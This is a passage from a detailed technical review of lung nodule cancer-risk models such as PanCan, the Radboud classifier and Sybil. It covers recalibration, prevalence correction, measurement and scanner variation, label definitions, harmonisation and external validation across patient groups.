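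Such differences don't by themselves make a model wrong. If the NLST has more spiculated nodules, the equation gives more nodules the extra points for spiculation, and the risks stay correct as long as spiculation raises the odds of cancer by the same factor in both populations. But when Winter and colleagues re-estimated all the weights on the NLST data, spiculation multiplied the odds of cancer by 4.3, against 2.2 in the original model. Emphysema had multiplied the odds by 1.3 in the Canadian data but made no detectable difference in the NLST. Being female multiplied them by 1.2 instead of 1.8, and the NLST data were compatible with no effect of sex. The weights for age, family history and upper-lobe position barely changed.

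### From a new intercept to new variables

Winter and colleagues then updated the equation in steps, each one changing more of it. The table gives the AUC for the main versions and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit that penalises every extra number estimated from the data, with lower values being better. The last two columns give each version's predicted risk for the example patient, a 62-year-old woman with emphysema, no family history, four nodules and a solid 8 mm nodule in an upper lobe. The first of these columns is for her nodule as it is, smooth, and the second shows her risk if it were spiculated.

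| Update | AUC | AIC | Her risk, smooth | Her risk, spiculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.905 | 1385 | 6.1% | 12.3% |
| New intercept only (−0.54) | 0.905 | 1333 | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| New intercept (−0.59) and slope (0.97) | 0.905 | 1335 | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| Also new weights for sex, emphysema and spiculation | 0.907 | 1317 | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| All weights re-estimated | 0.901 | 1324 | 1.8% | 7.3% |
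| New intercept and slope, new weights for emphysema, spiculation and nodule count, and pack-years added | 0.914 | 1288 | 1.7% | 6.9% |

(The last row assumes 57 pack-years, the average in the NLST sample. At 30 pack-years, the trial's minimum, her risk with a smooth nodule would be 1.1%.)

The new intercept alone brought more than half of the total improvement in fit, and re-estimating the slope as well added nothing. The correction is simple to apply. Her index was −2.74, subtracting 0.54 makes it −3.28, and the risk falls from 6.1% to 3.6%. The confidence interval for the correction runs from −0.71 to −0.36, which puts her risk between 3.1% and 4.3%. (The paper prints the upper limit as 0.36, evidently without its minus sign.)

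The correction takes the woman from just above the 6% threshold to well below it, although her nodule and her place in the ranking are unchanged. Because the correction multiplies everyone's odds by 0.58, an original score of 6% corresponds to a corrected risk of 3.6%. A programme that switched to the corrected risks but kept a 6% rule would in effect raise its threshold to 9.9% on the original scale. That may be what the programme wants, but it should be a deliberate choice.

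The intercept-only correction probably still overestimates her risk. It fixes the average over all nodules, but in the NLST 63 of 6,847 smooth nodules were malignant (0.9%), compared with 159 of 1,032 spiculated ones (15%). Size explains some of that gap. The versions with a new weight for spiculation also account for size, and they give a risk below 2% for her smooth nodule. All the updated versions give a risk of roughly 7% or 8% for the spiculated nodule.

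The model's ability to rank nodules by risk hardly changed. The best version had an AUC of 0.914, and the difference from the original could easily be chance (p = 0.59). Re-estimating every weight slightly lowered the AUC on the same nodules used for the fitting, which can happen because logistic regression maximises the likelihood of the outcomes and not the AUC. Winter and colleagues concluded that the variables in the model are not enough to separate malignant nodules from benign ones. Of the other variables they had tried, including body mass index, current smoking and asbestos exposure, only pack-years helped.

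Their two most elaborate versions, which re-estimated all the weights and added new variables, fitted about as badly as the original equation (AIC 1383 and 1388). Each extra variable can raise the AIC by at most 2, so the new variables can't explain the poor fit. The reason is probably that these versions entered nodule size as a plain diameter in millimetres. Its weight in both is +0.10, whereas the PanCan model's inverse-square-root term must have a negative weight. If so, the comparison slightly favours the curved size term that McWilliams and colleagues chose.

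An updated equation will appear more accurate on the data used to update it than on new data. Winter and colleagues estimated this bias by drawing 500 random resamples of their own data, and correcting for it lowered the best AUC from 0.914 to 0.912. This is internal validation, so the extended equation still needs a test outside the NLST. Calibration results can easily be biased in the same way. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) picked the calibration method with the lowest test-set error for *ARMD-Predict*, a system that predicts antibiotic resistance from hospital records, and then reported that same error. They acknowledge the problem and call for independent validation before clinical use.

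### Correcting for a different cancer prevalence

Fitting a new intercept requires several thousand nodules with known outcomes, or at least enough to include a fair number of cancers. If a clinic lacks such data but knows roughly how common cancer is among its nodules, it can sometimes calculate the new intercept from that rate.

The calculation starts from Bayes' rule. Suppose a share p of the nodules in the development cohort are malignant, and call everything the model uses about a nodule x. The odds that this nodule is malignant are

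[p / (1 − p)] × [frequency of x among malignant nodules / frequency of x among benign nodules].

The first bracket is the odds of cancer before anyone looks at the nodule, and the second measures how much its appearance should shift them. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the index is the log of the first bracket plus the log of the second. Now move the model to a clinic where the share of malignant nodules is q. If the second bracket is the same there, only the first term changes, and

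new index = old index + ln( [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)] ).

Suppose a nodule's appearance is three times as common among malignant nodules as among benign ones. In a cohort where 10% of nodules are malignant, its odds of malignancy are 1/9 × 3, a risk of 25%. In a cohort where 1% are malignant, the odds are 1/99 × 3, a risk of 2.9%. Both risks are correct in their own setting. Correcting for the difference in prevalence shifts every nodule's log-odds by the same amount, as a new intercept does, so it does not change the calibration slope or the AUC.

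The formula assumes that malignant nodules look the same in both places, that benign nodules do too, and that only their proportions differ. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) relies on the same assumption for medical images in general. In its workflow, a hospital first estimates the local prevalence from a source such as medical records, then refits the rescaling step, weighting each class by its new share divided by its old share. The workflow does not account for changes in how a disease appears or how the scanner produces images.

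The PanCan model's results in the NLST show that the formula can adjust risks in the wrong direction. In the PanCan study, 1.5% of nodules were malignant, compared with 2.8% in the NLST, so the formula adds 0.67 to every index and would raise the woman's risk from 6.1% to 11%. But the NLST outcomes required a correction of −0.54, which would lower her risk.

A logistic regression reproduces, on average, the cancer rate of its development cohort, so the PanCan model's predictions averaged about 1.5% in Canada. The same equation averaged 4% on the NLST nodules because they were larger and more often spiculated, and it already allows for both. This difference in case mix raised the predictions by more than the cancer rate rose, and adding a correction for prevalence would count the difference twice. The benign nodules also differed between the studies. In the NLST, 11% of them were spiculated,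 compared with 3% of all nodules, benign and malignant, in the PanCan study.

If one place has a higher cancer rate only because its nodules are larger and more suspicious-looking, the predicted risks need no correction. The formula applies when similar-looking nodules are more often malignant in one place than in the other, and the odds of malignancy differ by the same factor regardless of the nodules' appearance.

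### The Radboud classifier on incidental nodules

Dinnessen, Peeters and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a screening-trained DL model for pulmonary nodule malignancy estimation*, tested the Radboud classifier on incidental nodules, those found on CT scans done for reasons other than screening. All the scans came from one Dutch university hospital. The researchers, most of them from the group that built the classifier, looked for solid and part-solid nodules of 5 to 15 mm.

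The researchers found the malignant nodules by searching the Netherlands Cancer Registry for patients diagnosed with stage 1 lung cancer between 2010 and 2019 who had a chest CT in the two years before diagnosis. For the benign nodules, they ran a language-processing program over radiology reports from 2016 and 2017 and kept patients with no record of cancer in the registry. A radiologist with more than 20 years' experience marked the nodules. The team excluded patients with an earlier cancer, more than ten nodules or advanced scarring of the lungs. They also excluded obviously benign nodules, such as calcified ones. This left 49 malignant nodules in 48 patients and 359 benign nodules in 203 patients.

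The scans were much more varied than those of a screening trial. Only 15% used a low-dose protocol, and 54% were taken after an injection of contrast dye, which screening scans do not use. The comparison used version 2a of the PanCan model, which leaves out spiculation, because nobody had recorded that feature.

| Test nodules | Malignant | Benign | Classifier AUC | PanCan AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
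| All | 49 | 359 | 0.89 (0.85 to 0.93) | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Solid, size-matched | 47 | 47 | 0.78 (0.69 to 0.88) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.69) |

The classifier's lead could be due to chance on the full set of nodules (p = 0.27), but that is unlikely on the matched nodules (p < 0.01). The PanCan scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with nodule size, while the classifier's correlation with size was 0.52.

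All four AUCs are within 0.02 of those from the pooled European screening trials, both for nodules of 5 to 15 mm and for size-matched nodules. The classifier ranked nodules about as well despite the different patients, contrast dye and ordinary radiation doses.

Checking whether the predicted risks matched the observed cancer rate took an extra step, because 12% of the collected nodules were malignant, far more than a hospital sees. Dinnessen and colleagues estimated the real share at 1.1%, or 68 stage 1 cancers among 6,301 nodules of 5 to 15 mm, using earlier data on two Dutch hospitals, one of them the hospital in this study. To match that share, they drew repeatedly at random from their own benign nodules until they had 4,406 alongside the 49 malignant ones, so each benign nodule appears about 12 times on average.

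In this enlarged set the classifier overestimated the risk at every score. Among nodules with an average predicted risk of 25%, 5% were malignant. The curve has an odd peak at a score of about 45%, but that group had only eight nodules. Dinnessen and colleagues point out that repeated sampling also magnifies any bias in how they selected the benign nodules, because one atypical nodule is counted a dozen times.

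Whether the classifier's predicted risk is too high or too low depends on the share of cancers the researchers chose to simulate. Without the repetition, the 5% malignant becomes roughly 40%, so the classifier's 25% was too low for the 408 nodules as collected.

### How much of the error comes from prevalence

Dinnessen and colleagues suggest that the overestimate arose because large nodules are often infections in ordinary hospital patients but more often cancer in heavy smokers, and because a nodule's shape is less informative in a clinic. They did not calculate how much of the overestimate a lower cancer rate alone would produce, but their published figures allow a rough check.

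In the classifier's NLST training data, 7.8% of the nodules were malignant. Correcting for a prevalence of 1.1% multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.13, which lowers the log-odds by 2.02. A predicted risk of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, becomes 4.2% after the correction, close to the observed rate of about 5%. The difference in prevalence alone could therefore explain nearly all of the error at this point on the curve.

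Whether a predicted risk matches the observed cancer rate depends on the prevalence built into the model's scores, which need not be that of its training data. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) calls this the implicit prior, the prevalence consistent with the model's own probabilities. Platt rescaling could have changed the implicit prior of the Radboud classifier, because rescaled scores take on the prevalence of whichever set of nodules the developers used to fit the rescaling. In an introduction to the algorithm offered on Grand Challenge, the developers write that they did not calibrate the scores in their 2021 study, that the classifier "tends to be over-confident", and that they added this calibrator in September 2021.

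The developers do not name that data set in their fact sheet, and Dinnessen and colleagues do not state whether they used the raw or the rescaled scores. The table shows what a score of 25% would become in the Dutch hospital under different assumptions.

| Prevalence built into the scores | Source | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Training with equal numbers of malignant and benign nodules | 0.4% |
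| 7.8% | NLST training nodules | 4.2% |
| 7.4% | Danish nodules from the first external test | 4.5% |
| 2.3% | Baseline nodules from the three pooled European trials | 14% |

The two most likely sources, the NLST and Danish nodules, give nearly the same result, so the missing detail matters less than it otherwise would. Working backwards from the observed 5% gives a built-in prevalence of 6.6%, close to the prevalence in both sources.

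The corrected risk is uncertain because the 7.8% cancer rate covers NLST nodules of all sizes, while the 1.1% rate covers only nodules of 5 to 15 mm. A proper comparison would use the NLST rate for the same sizes. If that rate were 5%, the corrected risk would be 6.6%, and if it were 10%, the corrected risk would be 3.2%. The observed 5% is also imprecise because it depends on only those of the 49 cancers that had predicted risks between 20% and 30%.

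A match at one score can't show that only prevalence changed, as the formula assumes. The nearly unchanged AUC supports that assumption, because a change in prevalence alone wouldn't affect the AUC. But if hospital infections resemble tumours more than screening nodules do, as Dinnessen and colleagues suspect, some of the error has another cause. Over-confident scores would add further error and produce a calibration slope below 1, but the study gives a calibration plot without a slope. Fitting an intercept and slope to the hospital's nodules, with the benign ones weighted up to their real share, would separate these explanations better than a comparison at one score.

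The same calculation applies to screening. Malignant nodules made up 7.8% of the classifier's training set but 2.8% of Winter and colleagues' first-round nodules from the same trial. If the scores reflect the training prevalence, a score of 25% would mean a risk of about 10% on an ordinary NLST baseline scan and about 9% on the pooled European baseline scans. These are predictions from the formula, and differences in case mix could make them inaccurate, as happened with the PanCan model. On Grand Challenge, the developers advise testing the classifier on local patients before using it.

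### What recalibration cannot repair

A new intercept, or a new slope above 0, moves all the scores without changing their order. Two nodules from the Dutch hospital show what this leaves in place. One belonged to a 64-year-old man and was malignant, and the PanCan model gave it 5%. The other, in a 61-year-old man, was benign, and the model gave it 16%. With Winter and colleagues' correction of −0.54 the risks become 3% and 10%. They may now be right on average for nodules like these, and the malignant nodule still ranks below the benign one. (The classifier had these two the right way round, at 65% and 3%. Dinnessen and colleagues picked them as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.)

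Only new information, or different weights for the old information, can change how a model ranks the nodules. Winter and colleagues' attempt shows that different weights may achieve little. They gained 0.009 in AUC, using 222 cancers, more than most screening cohorts have, and a variable the original equation lacks.

A model can also rank one group of nodules poorly with little effect on its overall AUC. Peeters, Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation*, looked for such a group using the 20 networks in the Radboud classifier. For each nodule, they averaged the entropy of the 20 scores. Entropy is 0 when a network gives a risk of 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. They called a nodule uncertain if its average entropy was above 0.51, a threshold that 10% of the nodules in the Danish trial exceeded.

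They then applied the same cutoff to 374 nodules from patients at a Dutch university hospital, 207 of them malignant. Of the 374 nodules, 27% were uncertain. The classifier's AUC was 0.90 on the other nodules and 0.62 on the uncertain ones (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.73). In the Danish trial, the AUCs were 0.93 and 0.62, respectively. The uncertain nodules included larger benign ones and more hazy or partly hazy ones.

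The AUC is low partly because of how the uncertain group was selected. An entropy of 0.51 corresponds to a score of about 11% or 89%, so the group consists mostly of nodules with intermediate scores, and any model ranks nodules less well once the easy ones with very low or very high scores are removed. Yet doctors would most like guidance on the nodules with intermediate scores. Recalibration could correct the group's average risk, but it would not help a doctor much in choosing which of two uncertain nodules to investigate, because the malignant one would have the higher score only about six times in ten.

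## Measurements, scanners and cancer labels that differ between cohorts

A model can lose accuracy even on patients very similar to its development cohort, because hospitals differ in how readers describe nodules, how scanners produce images and how researchers decide which nodules were cancer. Ordinary differences between readers can change one patient's PanCan risk from 3% to 17%. In controlled comparisons, changes to the scan altered the scores of deep-learning classifiers but mostly did not change their AUC. The labels had a larger measured effect on AUC. In one German hospital, a classifier's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.74 when researchers included only nodules with a tissue diagnosis.

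### One patient, several readings

The 62-year-old woman from the worked example has a PanCan risk of 6.1%. Each row after the first changes one input that another reader might have recorded differently.

| Reading | PanCan risk |
|---|---|
| Solid, smooth, 8 mm, with emphysema and four nodules | 6.1% |
| 7 mm instead of 8 mm | 4.1% |
| 9 mm instead of 8 mm | 8.3% |
| Spiculated | 12.3% |
| Part-solid | 8.6% |
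| Non-solid | 5.4% |
| No emphysema | 4.6% |
| Eight nodules instead of four | 4.4% |

Her risk reaches 6% at a diameter of 7.97 mm, so with a reading of 7.9 mm she would not qualify for a three-month scan. Differences between readers can also add up. A reader who measures 7 mm and sees a smooth edge and no emphysema gets a risk of 3.1%, while one who measures 9 mm and sees spikes and emphysema gets 16.5%.

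### How far readers and software disagree

A difference of 1 mm is well within normal measurement variation. Long and colleagues cite a study in which one reader's measurements of small lesions varied by up to 20% between scans less than 15 minutes apart. For an 8 mm nodule, 20% is 1.6 mm either way, so the woman's risk could range from 3.1% to 9.8%.

Software reduces this variation, but programs differ from each other. In *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment*, Tokur, von Stackelberg and colleagues (2026) ran two measuring programs on 374 incidental nodules. The intraclass correlation between them, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.92, but diameters averaged 13 mm with one program and 11 mm with the other. The radiologists' reports averaged 12 mm. The correlation is high because the nodules ranged from 5 to 29 mm and a 2 mm difference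 is small relative to that range, but it can still move a nodule across a size threshold.

Measurement methods give different results partly because they define diameter differently. The PanCan model uses the longest diameter on a cross-section. Van Riel and colleagues show a woman's benign nodule that measured 7.8 mm by its longest diameter, 6.3 mm by the average of its longest and perpendicular diameters, and 5.3 mm by the diameter of a sphere fitted to it in three dimensions. With her other details, the PanCan equation would give risks of 5.6%, 2.9% and 1.6%. In the Danish trial, the earlier comparison of one manual and three software diameters found that changing the method hardly altered the AUC. When a definition gives smaller diameters, the measurements of most nodules fall together, so their ranking changes little, but the predicted risks come out too low. A programme whose software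 reports mean diameters would therefore do better with PanCan-MD, the version fitted to them.

Spiculation matters more, because it doubles the woman's risk and scoring it takes judgement. Readers disagree about it so often that Dinnessen and colleagues chose not to have it scored. In the Danish reader study, van Riel and colleagues had one radiologist score spiculation for the equation and seven readers score it separately. The radiologist saw it in 22 of 62 cancers and 7 of 118 size-matched benign nodules. A majority of the seven readers saw it in 20 of the cancers and 4 of the benign nodules. These totals are close, but they show little about how much individual readers differ, because a majority vote cancels out their differences.

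Readers in the NLST recorded spiculation several times as often as readers in the PanCan study. They may have had different reading habits, or the nodules may have really differed, since those in the NLST were larger. One group of readers would have to score scans from both studies to separate these explanations.

For nodule type, Tokur and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.44 and 0.46 for each pairing of the two programs and the radiologists' reports. These values are low, but the reports classified 96% of the nodules as solid, and when one category is so common, a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. One program classified 342 of the 374 nodules as solid and the reports 359, so they disagreed on at least 17.

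Emphysema enters the equation as a yes or no, however much of the lung it affects, and its definition seems to differ between cohorts. Winter and colleagues found it in 33% of the NLST participants they analysed. In Long and colleagues' sample from the same trial, 333 of 478 people (70%) had it, including 64% of those without cancer. Random sampling can't explain a gap that wide. The two teams may have used different parts of the trial's records, such as a single scan in one case and any scan in the other. In the Danish trial the figure was 68%, but only one radiologist assessed the scans, so it's unknown how a second reader would have scored them. Differing definitions of emphysema could plausibly reduce accuracy, but this hasn't been established.

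Long and colleagues' main experiment shows the combined effect of several of these differences. They calculated version 2b twice for 478 NLST patients, once from the trial radiologists' readings and once from those of software made by Qure.ai, a company that employs some of the team. Age, sex, family history and emphysema came from the trial's records both times, so only the nodule descriptions differed.

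| | Radiologists' readings | Software readings |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules found | 821 | 1,638 |
| Average risk, patients with cancer | 14.4% | 18.8% |
| Average risk, patients without cancer | 4.3% | 7.4% |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Cancers at or above the 5% threshold | 57% | 69% |
| Benign cases below it | 82% | 65% |

The drop in AUC narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), but individual patients' scores changed far more. The two versions put 27% of patients on opposite sides of the 5% risk threshold (kappa 0.46). Doubling the nodule count lowers each nodule's score, so the higher average scores must come from other readings, such as larger diameters, or from suspicious-looking spots that the radiologists had not listed. Nobody checked which of the extra nodules were real.

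### Slice thickness, kernels and dose

Deep-learning classifiers avoid some of these disagreements because they use the image directly, but the image depends on the scanner's settings. Thick slices blend a small nodule with the air above and below it. A lower radiation dose makes the image grainier. The scanner also applies a filter, called the reconstruction kernel, when it builds the image. A soft kernel smooths the image, while a sharp one brings out edges and grain.

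A scanner can build two images from one set of X-ray readings, so the effect of the kernel can be isolated. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, ran a nodule detector on soft and sharp versions of the same NLST scans. For 155 nodules, the measured diameters differed by 0.27 mm on average, which is less than the 0.41 mm that Soliman treats as normal variation between repeat scans. In a larger set, changing only the kernel moved 12% of the nodules of 6 to 10 mm across the 6 or 8 mm thresholds used in guidelines for incidental nodules. The detector's confidence scores were about the same with either kernel. The detector does not estimate malignancy, but its diameters could be used in the PanCan equation, where a decrease or increase of 0.27 mm would change the woman's risk to 5.5% or 6.7%.

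Other measuring software shows similar effects. *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on volumetric accuracy and image quality* reports that volume errors in scans of artificial nodules of known size were larger with a sharp lung kernel than with a soft one at every dose. *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* reports that, on baseline scans from a Chinese screening programme, changing the kernel altered the software's sensitivity and its classification of nodule type, while changing the slice thickness had no substantial effect on either.

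The most direct test on a cancer-risk model is in *Significance of Image Reconstruction Parameters for Future Lung Cancer Risk Prediction*, where Simon, Mikhael and colleagues ran Sybil on pairs of NLST image series that differed only in kernel or slice thickness.

| Comparison | Pairs | One-year AUC | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard or bone kernel | 1,049 | 0.84 or 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Standard or lung kernel | 1,961 | 0.98 or 0.98 | 0.81 |
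| 2 mm or 5 mm slices | 1,288 | 0.98 or 0.99 | 0.68 |

The AUC varied much more between the sets of scans (0.84 to 0.98) than between the two versions of any set, so case mix or the small number of cancers evidently mattered more than the reconstruction. Simon and colleagues then compared a combination of the best-performing settings with the worst combination, and the AUCs differed for cancers diagnosed in years two to four (p = 0.03). Because they chose the combinations after seeing the results, that p-value is probably too small.

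Sybil's developers trained it on other NLST scans with the same mixture of kernels and slice thicknesses, so the test doesn't cover settings that were new to the model. An AUC can also stay the same while every score changes. *Exploring the impact of acquisition and reconstruction parameters* (2024) reports that Sybil's risk scores varied when researchers reconstructed 169 screening scans with three kernels and two slice thicknesses. That variation would matter to a programme with a fixed threshold even if the ranking held.

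Peters, Solomon and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of CT dose reduction on AI-driven malignancy estimation*, measured how lower CT doses shift the scores of a commercial classifier trained on the NLST. They simulated lower doses by adding noise to the scans of 196 cancers, then sorted the scores into risk groups of below 5%, 5% to 65%, and above 65%.

| | Original dose | 25% of the dose | 5% of the dose |
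|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers in the lowest group | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| Cancers in the highest group | 114 | 110 | 102 |
| Moved to a lower group | | 8 | 22 |
| Moved to a higher group | | 5 | 7 |

At a quarter of the dose, about what a screening scan uses, the losses were slight. They became significant at a twentieth, which is less than screening programmes normally use. Every nodule was malignant, so the experiment can't show whether benign nodules would also have scored lower, in which case the ranking might have stayed the same. The software also rejected the scans of 41 patients, for reasons such as slices thicker than 4 mm or a nodule it couldn't outline, and published accuracy covers only the scans that a program accepts.

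Simulated changes are an imperfect guide to real ones. Soliman's simulated kernel shifted diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real one, but changed the image's fine texture much less. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an earlier paper by Soliman, reports that the same type of detector performed consistently as simulated dose fell but did worse with 5 mm slices. Added noise makes some points brighter and others darker, so a nodule's average brightness stays the same, whereas thick slices lower it by averaging the nodule with the surrounding lung.

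*Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Bertolaccini, Chiari and colleagues, 2026) also describes a test on thick slices, using 102 routine scans with 5 mm sections. Two commercial detectors found 80% to 89% of the nodules and masses, while radiologists found 90% to 94% with fewer false alarms. Slice thickness may have contributed to the detectors' weaker results, but this can't be confirmed without thin-slice versions of the same scans.

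### Contrast dye and scanner makers

Contrast dye could mislead a classifier because doctors use it more often when they are worried. In Tokur and colleagues' hospital, 51% of the patients with cancer had received it, compared with 21% of those without. A program that only detected the dye would have an AUC of 0.65 on these patients. The best of the three commercial tools, made by Optellum, still outperformed the other two at most thresholds both with and without dye, so the dye doesn't explain its lead. Measuring how dye changes a given nodule's score would require scans of the same patient with and without it.

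Evidence on scanner makers is similarly indirect. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) describes scans of an artificial body taken on different machines under one protocol. The images still clustered by maker and model. A classifier could pick up those differences, but the clustering doesn't show that it would lose accuracy. Simon and colleagues found no significant difference in Sybil's performance between Siemens and Toshiba scanners.

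Researchers can't always tell from a scan's records how its images were reconstructed. Manufacturers name their reconstruction kernels differently, so Bodard and colleagues had to sort Siemens codes such as B80f and GE names such as LUNG into common groups. Soliman found the label "STANDARD" on images from two different reconstruction methods. Four simple measurements of the images distinguished the two methods almost perfectly.

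### Deciding which nodule was the cancer

Because the NLST recorded cancer by patient, researchers must infer which nodule was malignant, and the rule they choose affects the AUC. For example, the woman might develop cancer from one of her three 4 mm lower-lobe nodules, which score 0.3% each.

| Rule | Score that counts for her cancer |
|---|---|
| Assume the largest nodule was the cancer | 6.1% |
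| Use the patient's highest score | 6.1% |
| Match the nodule to the tumour's location | 0.3% |
| Leave out cancer patients with several nodules | None |

Only matching cancers to nodules by location shows when the model missed a cancer, and even that can fail when several nodules lie in the same place. Dinnessen and colleagues excluded patients whose tumour their radiologist couldn't find on earlier scans, even with the cancer registry's description. Those tumours were probably among the hardest to see, so excluding them is likely to raise the AUC.

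The choice of scan also matters. Van Riel and colleagues used the first scan on which a screening radiologist had marked the cancer, while Tokur and colleagues used the last scan before diagnosis. Tumours have had more time to grow by the last scan, and the models are best at ranking nodules by size.

### What counts as benign

A benign label usually means that nobody found cancer within a certain time. In the Danish reader study, two of the 120 size-matched "benign" nodules turned out to be cancer during nine years of follow-up, and van Riel and colleagues moved them to the cancer group. The interval between scan and diagnosis averaged 20.5 months and reached 86 months. With a two-year limit, some of these cancers would have counted as benign, and low scores for them would have counted as correct. That fits the NLST and the pooled European trials, where longer follow-up lowered the AUC.

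Very long follow-up has the opposite problem, because it counts cancers that were not yet visible on the scan. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that Sybil's AUC fell from 0.91 at one year to 0.74 at six years in a newer group of patients, much as it had in the NLST.

Researchers can also make a test easier by leaving out uncertain cases. Under the rule described in *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction*, people counted as cancer-free only if at least one later scan looked negative. That rule excludes anyone who never returned. It also excludes people with no diagnosis whose later scans all looked suspicious, and the benign nodules in this group are among the hardest to classify. *Potential added value of an AI software with prediction of malignancy* left nodules of undetermined status out of its accuracy figures.

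Some labels don't involve a diagnosis. In LIDC, a public collection that several developers have trained on, radiologists rated each nodule's likelihood of malignancy from 1 to 5. *Efficient pulmonary nodules classification using radiomics and different artificial intelligence strategies* treated ratings of 1 and 2 as benign and 4 and 5 as malignant, and dropped the nodules in between. A high AUC on such a set means that the model agrees with radiologists about the clear cases.

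Tokur and colleagues measured how much the definition of benign can affect a model's measured accuracy. Tissue samples had confirmed all 189 cancers but only 40 of the 185 benign nodules. The other 145 counted as benign because they had not changed suspiciously in at least two years. Removing those 145 nodules lowered the AUC of Optellum's score from 0.89 to 0.74, and that of another program's Lung-RADS categories from 0.77 to 0.59. Doctors had presumably found the remaining 40 worrying enough to sample, which makes them harder to tell from cancer. Both drops are many times larger than any change in one-year AUC that Simon and colleagues got from a single kernel or slice setting.

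### What image harmonisation recovers

Harmonisation means making scans from different machines more alike, or correcting the numbers computed from them. It can't fix inconsistent labels or emphysema readings, and researchers who have isolated the effect of the image on a model's AUC have found little loss that harmonisation could recover.

The simplest approach is to match scanner settings in advance, though this helps only with future scans. Jordan and Misseldine (2025), in *Quantitative CT reconstruction kernel harmonization for multi‐site lung cancer screening*, scanned a test object on six scanner models from three makers. They measured the sharpness and noise of each reconstruction kernel, chose one as the reference and looked for the closest match on the other machines.

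Software can convert existing scans to match a reference dose and kernel. Yadav, Welland and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques*, reconstructed 100 screening scans at three simulated doses with three kernels, then trained networks to convert eight of the nine versions into the ninth, the reference. To test whether this helped a nodule model, they compared the internal features that DeepLungIPN computed from each version. Average agreement with the reference, where 1 means identical values, rose from 0.68 before conversion to 0.84 with the best method. Agreement for texture measurements rose more, from 0.50 to 0.97.

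Most of the loss in feature agreement occurred at doses that screening programmes don't use. At full dose, when only the kernel changed, DeepLungIPN's features agreed well (above 0.9) without any conversion. At lower doses, none of the trained networks raised agreement to that level. Yadav and colleagues have not yet tested whether more consistent features lead to more accurate diagnoses.

ComBat is a statistical method that shifts and rescales the features from each scanner or setting until they match, without changing the image. In *Training set augmentation and biology-aware harmonization improve radiomic models*, Huchthausen, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied it to 107 radiomic features from early nodules and from later, more obvious ones. Before correction, 15% of the features were free of detectable scanner effects. Correcting all the scans together lowered this to 13%, partly because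 contrast dye affects tumours and benign tissue differently. Correcting the early, later benign and later malignant scans as three separate groups raised it to 94%.

A hospital can't sort a new patient's nodule into the benign or malignant group before the diagnosis. Huchthausen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on early nodules, which they had corrected as one group. As they added later scans to the training data, the model improved steadily if they had corrected the benign and malignant groups separately, but with a single correction the gains reversed after the first quarter of the extra data. They discarded features that still showed scanner effects, though, which left the model only about 14 features after the single correction, compared with 100 after separate corrections. The test scans came from only 39 patients.

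Removing more of the scanner's influence doesn't necessarily improve the predictions. *Evaluation of radiomic feature harmonization techniques for benign and malignant pulmonary nodules* compared correcting the two types of nodule separately with using a single correction that allowed for the difference between them. Separate correction freed 91% of the features from scanner effects and the single correction freed 27%, but the two led to similar AUCs.

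## Other hospitals, clinical settings and patient groups

Screening trials scan heavy smokers under a fixed protocol, whereas hospitals find nodules in a wider range of people, including some who came in with a cough or for a check-up after an earlier cancer. When Li tested eight models on nine groups of American patients, no model did best in every group, and the PanCan model's AUC ranged from 0.885 to 0.497. Sybil has ranked people by cancer risk well in several screening programmes, including one in Chicago where most participants were Black. But in Koreans who had smoked little or not at all, it predicted cancers that were not yet visible hardly better than guessing. Some of the published drops in performance are based on so few cancers that chance could explain them.

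### Eight models on nine groups of patients

Two of Li's eight models, the PanCan and Mayo Clinic models, are equations. Sybil and a network by Liao and colleagues use a single scan. DLSTM and TDViT use several scans of the same patient and the time between them. DeepLungScreening combines a scan with facts such as age and smoking history, and DeepLungIPN also uses the blood level of a protein fragment called CYFRA 21-1.

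The models predict cancer over periods of one to six years, so Li retrained four of the image models on 5,436 NLST patients, all to predict cancer within two years. Li ran the other four models as published. Many test groups lacked data that a model needed, such as radiologists' descriptions of the nodules, so Li could run only 47 of the 72 combinations of model and test group.

| Test group | How the nodules came to light | Patients | With cancer | PanCan AUC | Sybil AUC | Highest AUC |
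|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLST, held-out part | Screening | 898 | 149 | 0.789 | 0.881 | Sybil, 0.881 |
| Vanderbilt programme | Screening | 882 | 24 | not run | 0.779 | DeepLungScreening, 0.810 |
| Vanderbilt, patients with three scans | Screening or incidental | 219 | 37 | not run | 0.763 | TDViT, 0.773 |
| Vanderbilt and its veterans' hospital | Incidental | 364 | 238 | 0.716 | 0.700 | DeepLungIPN, 0.856 |
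| Pittsburgh | Incidental | 117 | 48 | 0.885 | 0.889 | DeepLungIPN, 0.936 |
| DECAMP, 12 centres | Incidental, size-matched | 131 | 64 | 0.662 | 0.606 | TDViT, 0.823 |
| Colorado | Incidental | 115 | 57 | 0.713 | 0.764 | DeepLungIPN, 0.851 |
| Vanderbilt biopsies | Chosen for biopsy | 373 | 230 | 0.497 | 0.623 | Sybil, 0.623 |

(The ninth group consists of the 896 held-out NLST patients who had a nodule of at least 4 mm, so it is almost the same as the first row. The PanCan figure in that row comes from it.)

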